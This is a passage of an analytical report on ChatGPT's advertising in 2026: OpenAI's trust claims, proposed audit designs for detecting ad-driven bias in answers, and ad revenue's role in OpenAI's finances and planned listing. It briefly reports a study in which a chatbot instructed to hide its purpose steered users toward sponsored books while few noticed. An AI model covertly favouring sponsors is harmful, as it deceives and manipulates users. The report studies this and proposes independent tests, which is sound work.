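In August, annualized ad revenue was less than a dollar per weekly user. That probably doesn't cover much of the cost of a free account, so the argument that ads support free access depends mainly on future growth.

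### Have users lost trust?

On March 26, OpenAI said that it was seeing "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed the ads. On August 31, it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" as the ads expanded.

OpenAI published no figures with either statement. It did not say what questions it asked, how many people answered or how small a change it could have detected. Nor did it say whether it had compared people who saw ads with similar people who did not. That comparison matters because fewer than 20% of users saw an ad on a given day in March. If ads lowered a trust score by five points among a fifth of users, the average for all users would fall by only one point.

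A low dismissal rate is also hard to interpret, because neither people who find an ad useful nor people who scroll past without looking dismiss it. At the click rate Similarweb measured in May, more than 99% of ad views did not lead to a click, so many people may be ignoring the ads.

Independent surveys suggest that people dislike the idea of ads in chatbots but will put up with them. Just as the ad test was starting, Forrester polled 409 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who used AI to answer questions. 83% said they would keep using free services after ads arrived, and 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. The sample did not represent the general population, and most participants had not yet seen an ad in ChatGPT.

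An earlier survey found stronger opposition. In April 2025, 64.6% of 48 participants called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). Many worried that hidden ads would influence them without their noticing. The sample was very small, and the question concerned ads within answers, which people may dislike more than a labeled card below the answer.

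User numbers show no sign of a mass departure. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users early in the year, according to a figure Altman gave employees, and more than 1 billion by the end of August. But the ads ran in only nine countries until late August, so growth elsewhere could hide losses in those markets. People may also keep using a service they trust less, especially if it is free and they are used to it.

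Even excellent data on users' trust could not show that ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertisers. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its purpose, participants chose sponsored books twice as often as expected by chance, yet only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. So users might keep trusting a chatbot that quietly favored sponsors.

### How outsiders could test the answers

A convincing test would compare how often ChatGPT recommends a company when it is advertising and when it isn't. Researchers could recruit businesses willing to run ads only in randomly chosen weeks, and ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions every week. If ChatGPT recommended the companies equally often in weeks with and without ads, that would suggest buying ads has no immediate effect on its answers.

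The researchers would need many answers, because ChatGPT's recommendations vary widely. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 117 real shopping questions three times each. On average, only about 18% of the products named in two replies to the same question appeared in both. A screenshot of ChatGPT recommending an advertiser therefore proves very little, since the next reply might recommend a different company.

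Suppose ChatGPT normally mentions a company in 4% of relevant answers. Researchers would need about 550 answers with the ads on and 550 with them off to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 6,700 of each to detect an increase to 5%. The real numbers would be higher, because repeated answers to one question are not fully independent. Lurie and colleagues held more than 127,000 conversations, so a test of this size is feasible.

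Researchers would also have to use the same ChatGPT website or app as consumers. Many studies use OpenAI's API because it is easier to automate, but when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to the API and the consumer version, the websites cited in each pair of replies overlapped by only 12% on average.

Turning campaigns on and off would miss some kinds of influence, so researchers would need several tests:

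| Test | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn companies' ads on and off at random | A quick advantage from buying ads | Favoritism that continues after a campaign stops |
| Ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads | Answers that change only for people who see ads | Changes that affect every plan |
| Ask the same questions over several years | A gradual shift toward shopping or longer chats | The cause of the shift |
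| Inspect OpenAI's training data, instructions and records | Advertiser information that reaches the answering model | Anything OpenAI does not hand over |

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have provided part of a baseline for the multi-year test. In September, ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. It asked a follow-up question in 82% of those answers, compared with 94% for Gemini. The researchers did not compare ChatGPT with its behavior before the ads, so neither figure shows an effect of advertising. Gemini asked follow-up questions more often, which also shows that a chatbot can prolong conversations without having ads to sell.

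The EU's Digital Services Act may make such tests easier, at least for ChatGPT's search function. A public ad archive under the act could show which companies were advertising in a given week, so researchers could compare them with similar companies that were not. Companies may advertise more when they launch a popular product, which ChatGPT might recommend anyway, and researchers would have to account for this because advertising isn't randomly assigned.

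OpenAI could run a better test itself by withholding ads from a random group of users, comparing the brands in their answers with those in the answers of users who see ads, and letting an outside auditor publish the results. The test could also measure trust in both groups, which would provide data on the claims the company made in March and August.

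## How much do ads matter to OpenAI's finances and a possible 2027 listing?

Ads supplied about 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026, too little to change its finances much. But in the spring, OpenAI told investors to expect $100 billion in ad revenue in 2030, more than a third of the total revenue it had forecast for that year. If OpenAI lists in 2027 as planned, the price investors will pay for its shares will depend partly on whether they believe the ad forecast.

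### How each of the four revenue lines grows

OpenAI earns money from consumer subscriptions, products for organizations, APIs and ads. Friar (2026), the company's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that it had applied one principle to all of them: revenue should grow with the value people get from the models.

OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February, according to *OpenAI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. If they all paid the $20 monthly price of Plus, subscriptions would bring in $12 billion a year. The real figure is uncertain because the Go plan costs less and Pro costs up to $500 a month. An ad business with a $2 billion run rate brings in the same revenue as about 8.3 million Plus subscriptions.

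Organizations pay for each employee who uses ChatGPT and buy extra credits when employees exceed their allowance, so this revenue can grow even if the number of employees stays the same. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now supplied more than half of revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. With total annualized revenue of about $50 billion, the enterprise business would have added at least $12.5 billion in three months, more than twelve times the annualized revenue from ads at the end of August. OpenAI has not said how much of the enterprise revenue comes from APIs, which many of the same companies use.

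API customers pay by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Prices have fallen steeply, so usage has to grow quickly to keep revenue level. By Sacra's figures, a job with 10 million tokens of input and 1 million of output would have cost $360 on GPT-4 in 2023 and costs $30 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Usage has grown fast enough so far. In January 2026, Altman announced that the API business had added about $1 billion in annualized revenue in one month, The Decoder reported. The ad business took more than six months to reach that amount.

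Ad revenue depends on three numbers:

ad revenue = users × ads shown per user × average price per ad

OpenAI can increase its ad revenue just by showing ads beside more of the replies ChatGPT already gives, and none of its other sources of revenue can grow that way.

### Advertising's share of the total

| Time in 2026 | Ads, annualized | All revenue, annualized | Ads' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $0.1 billion | About $23 billion | 0.4% |
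| Summer | $1 billion | About $40 billion | 2.5% |
| November, before the holidays | $2 billion | About $50 billion | 4% |

The March total is first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion multiplied by four. The $40 billion is Sacra's figure for July. Total revenue was still rising when ads reached an annualized $1 billion in late August, so their share was probably a little below 2.5% then.

In 2026, ads will probably earn $0.7 to $0.8 billion, about 2% of the $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected. The $3 billion rate from Cyber Monday is 6% of $50 billion, but that compares a shopping peak with a more ordinary period.

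*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's annualized revenue as a combination of revenue from active subscriptions and a projection of customers' usage spending based on recent data. Sacra adds that the figure excludes licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals. Neither description mentions ads. If OpenAI counts ads separately, they made up $2 billion of $52 billion in November, or 3.8%, so their share hardly changes.

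How the companies count sales through partners makes a much bigger difference. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for a model, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Mills found that the $70 billion news outlets reported for OpenAI in September came from an attempt to count its sales Anthropic's way, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Ad revenue of $2 billion would be less than 3% of that total.

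OpenAI's quarterly revenue is consistent with the $50 billion annualized rate. Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure works out to an average annualized rate of $40 billion, which fits a rise from about $30 billion at the start of the quarter to $50 billion at the end. If the rate stayed at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.6 billion and the year's total would be $35 billion, the same as the company's projection.

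### Flat revenue and large losses

OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the fourth quarter, the Wall Street Journal reported on December 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*, writes that consumers and businesses both spent less in October and November than OpenAI expected, and that the newspaper's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model.

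In its reply, OpenAI said its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and pointed to new opportunities in cybersecurity. It told Forlini it was becoming "increasingly diversified". Annualized ad revenue had roughly doubled since August, but that added only about $1 billion. A shortfall of nearly 20% implies OpenAI had expected about $62 billion, so the gap was about $12 billion, or six times the size of the ad business before the holidays.

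Growth in ad revenue may also have hidden a small decline in OpenAI's other revenue. If ads grew steadily from $1 billion in late August to $2 billion on November 20, they added about $0.7 billion after the end of September. If total revenue stayed exactly the same over that period, other revenue fell by that amount. The published $50 billion figure is too rounded to show whether this happened.

OpenAI's losses are much larger than its ad revenue. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Some other reports give $13.5 billion because they include $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, which the adjusted figure leaves out. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

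On the growth assumptions used earlier for the run rate, ads earned about $215 million in the third quarter, some 2% of revenue. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion from the second quarter, and ads supplied roughly $160 million of the increase, or 5%. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) claims that the growth came partly from breaking a promise about ads. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed it to demand for newer models and enterprise products.

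OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned. At that rate, the $130 billion on its balance sheet would last just under three years, and what its ads are likely to earn in 2026 would cover about six days of that cash use.

### The forecast for 2027 to 2030

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the ad forecast that OpenAI had given investors:

| Year | Forecast ad revenue | Compared with the year before |
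|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 times |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 times |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 times |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 times |

The forecast assumes that 2.75 billion people will use OpenAI's products each week by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI expected total revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. If both forecasts are part of the same set of projections, ads would supply about 36% of that revenue.

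Since the ads will miss the 2026 figure by a wide margin, revenue would have to grow about 15-fold in one year to reach $11 billion in 2027. This is more plausible because the business will enter 2027 much larger than its 2026 average. Starting from an annualized rate of $2 billion in January, the rate would have to double about every 13 weeks, and it took nine to twelve weeks to double between August and November. But percentage growth was already slowing. If the annualized rate instead rose by the same dollar amount each week, it would have to reach $20 billion by the end of 2027, rising by about $350 million a week, four times as much as in the autumn.

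### Revenue per user

OpenAI cannot reach $100 billion through new users alone. It would also have to earn far more from each one.

| | Ad revenue | Users | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, August 2026 | $1 billion run rate | 1 billion weekly | $1 |
| ChatGPT, November 2026 | $2 billion run rate | 1.2 billion weekly | $1.67 |
| OpenAI forecast, 2030 | $100 billion | 2.75 billion weekly | $36 |
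| Meta, 2025 | Nearly $200 billion | About 3.6 billion daily | About $55 |

A hundredfold increase from August would therefore mean 2.75 times as many users and 36 times as much revenue from each. Google earned nearly $300 billion from ads in 2025 but does not publish a combined user count for its services. If 4 billion people used them, it earned about $75 per user.

At $36, OpenAI would earn about two thirds as much per user as Meta does. Meta's figure is per daily user, and daily users see more ads than people who visit once a week, so OpenAI would have to make up for less frequent visits. Revenue per user also depends on where users live. In the fourth quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published regional figures for Facebook, it earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 in Asia and the Pacific. Much of ChatGPT's growth is in countries like India,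 where ad prices are low.

Revenue of $36 per user a year is about 70 cents a week. To bring in that much, each user would have to see about 23 ads a week at $30 per thousand impressions, or about 46 at $15. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT counted about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. At that level of use, even with the $30 price, nearly every reply would need an ad, including replies about homework and code, which few advertisers want to appear beside.

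OpenAI could ease this by getting people to use ChatGPT more, placing several ads under one reply, or charging more per ad. Higher prices would require better results for advertisers. At the online shops Kaiser and Schulze studied, ChatGPT ads would have had to cost about $0.72 a click, less than half the price in the study, to match Google's return, even if visitors from ChatGPT had spent as much as visitors from Google. Software, finance and travel companies can pay more per customer than most shops, so the forecast probably depends heavily on them.

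Axios noted that ChatGPT's users often state their goals directly, while Google and Meta built their businesses by inferring what people want from searches and behavior. That difference could justify high ad prices, because someone who describes a budget, a destination and a travel date is worth more to a hotel than someone who likes pictures of beaches. The advantage is limited to conversations in which people are about to spend money.

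### What ads add to the case for a listing

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and every reply to them costs OpenAI money to compute. Before February, a free user brought in revenue only by subscribing later or persuading an employer to buy ChatGPT. Ads let OpenAI earn something from free users who do neither. They also give investors a reason to see the large free audience as an asset rather than mainly an expense, which would help OpenAI sell them shares.

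OpenAI has not disclosed its advertising margins, so it is unknown whether ads make free users profitable. Sacra puts the company's inference costs, the cost of running its models for customers, at $8.4 billion in 2025 and a projected $14.1 billion in 2026, but does not divide them between free and paying users. If free users accounted for half of the 2026 total, they would cost about $7 billion, and ads would cover roughly a tenth of that.

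An additional ad may be profitable even if the free service as a whole loses money. OpenAI computes the reply whether or not an ad appears below it, so the ad adds only the cost of the models that match and check it, the sales staff and the billing. An advertising margin that counted only those costs could be high, so investors who see a margin in OpenAI's accounts will need to know which costs it includes.

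The forecast also affects how much money OpenAI must raise. Its annual ad revenue figures for 2026 to 2030 add up to $191.5 billion. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in over the same five years. If that projection includes the full ad forecast, a large shortfall in ad revenue would mean raising much more from investors or lenders.

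### Listing plans and valuations

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. In August, Friar told employees the company was aiming to list by 2027, and eleven days later OpenAI announced the $1 billion ad run rate. Rijo noted that the company was then under pressure to justify its $852 billion valuation. On September 15, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Sacra attributes the decision to concerns about AI safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December 1, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027.

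OpenAI has also been trying to raise money privately before it lists. The valuations in news reports are a mixture of completed deals and targets:

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | $852 billion | Completed round of $122 billion |
| June 8 | More than $1 trillion | Target for the listing |
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion | Investors' offer in talks, while OpenAI sought $1.5 trillion |
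| September | At least $1.4 trillion | Target for a $30 billion round |
| December 1 | $1.25 trillion | Target for a round of up to $20 billion, still open |

*OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) is the source of the figures for the mid-September talks. OpenAI lowered its targets after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. It had secured about $11 billion by the start of December and gave investors more time to commit the rest, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients wanted to take part.

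A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times OpenAI's annualized revenue. At the same multiple, an ad business with a $2 billion run rate would be worth $50 billion, or 4% of the company's value. Investors might pay a higher multiple for ads because ad revenue is growing faster than the rest, but they would have to trust the forecast for the end of the decade to value ads at much more than 4% of the company.

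### A future main business or a sign of strain

OpenAI's own forecast for its ads is the most optimistic. Axios called the forecast the clearest sign yet that the company sees advertising as a core part of its future. Battelle thinks Altman hopes Wall Street will see OpenAI as it saw Google in 2004 and Facebook later, as a company that advertising could make enormously valuable.

Battelle's comparison with Google's early growth implies a more modest $33 billion in the fifth year, still more than 16 times the November run rate. That is $12 for each of 2.75 billion users, which requires far fewer ads than $36 does. On that path, advertising would become a substantial business but would pay for much less of OpenAI's computing than the company has told investors to expect.

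Critics see the ads as evidence that OpenAI needs money. The Decoder connected their launch to OpenAI's commitments to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing power over the coming years. Landymore presented them as a reversal by a company whose losses keep growing, and Battelle read the August announcement as an attempt to make OpenAI look good before a listing.

The timing supports part of this criticism. OpenAI announced the ads in January, when its revenue was tripling each year, so the autumn slowdown cannot explain the decision. But OpenAI had already made its computing commitments, which give it a reason to seek every available source of revenue even when sales are growing quickly. The ads are still too small to relieve the financial strain.

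Google makes the optimistic forecast harder to achieve because it competes with OpenAI for both users and advertisers. Its Neon model, released in November, has been taking market share, Forlini reported. Advertisers already have Google accounts and years of results to compare, and they can advertise inside a chatbot through AI Mode. Google can also pay for AI products out of its existing ad revenue. If Google keeps its Gemini assistant free of ads, OpenAI will risk losing users each time it shows them more ads. OpenAI could then have trouble increasing both its number of users and its revenue per user, both of which the 2030 forecast depends on.

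### Anthropic's listing without ads

Anthropic, which has pledged to keep its chatbot Claude ad-free, went public in November in the largest stock market listing ever. It raised $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, according to Landymore. Investors had first expected a valuation of $2 trillion, but by December 4 the shares were trading 45% above their initial price, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion.

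| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Ads | About 2% of revenue, estimated | None |

The revenue figures overstate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic records the full price of sales through cloud partners, but the difference in margins is too large for accounting to explain. Dina also reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million before adjustments, so it is profitable only when some costs are excluded.

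Anthropic's listing shows that investors will pay a very high price for an AI company with no advertising. OpenAI may still need ads because it has far more free users to support. But its enterprise revenue is also growing quickly, and in the third quarter alone it added more than ads are forecast to earn in all of 2027.
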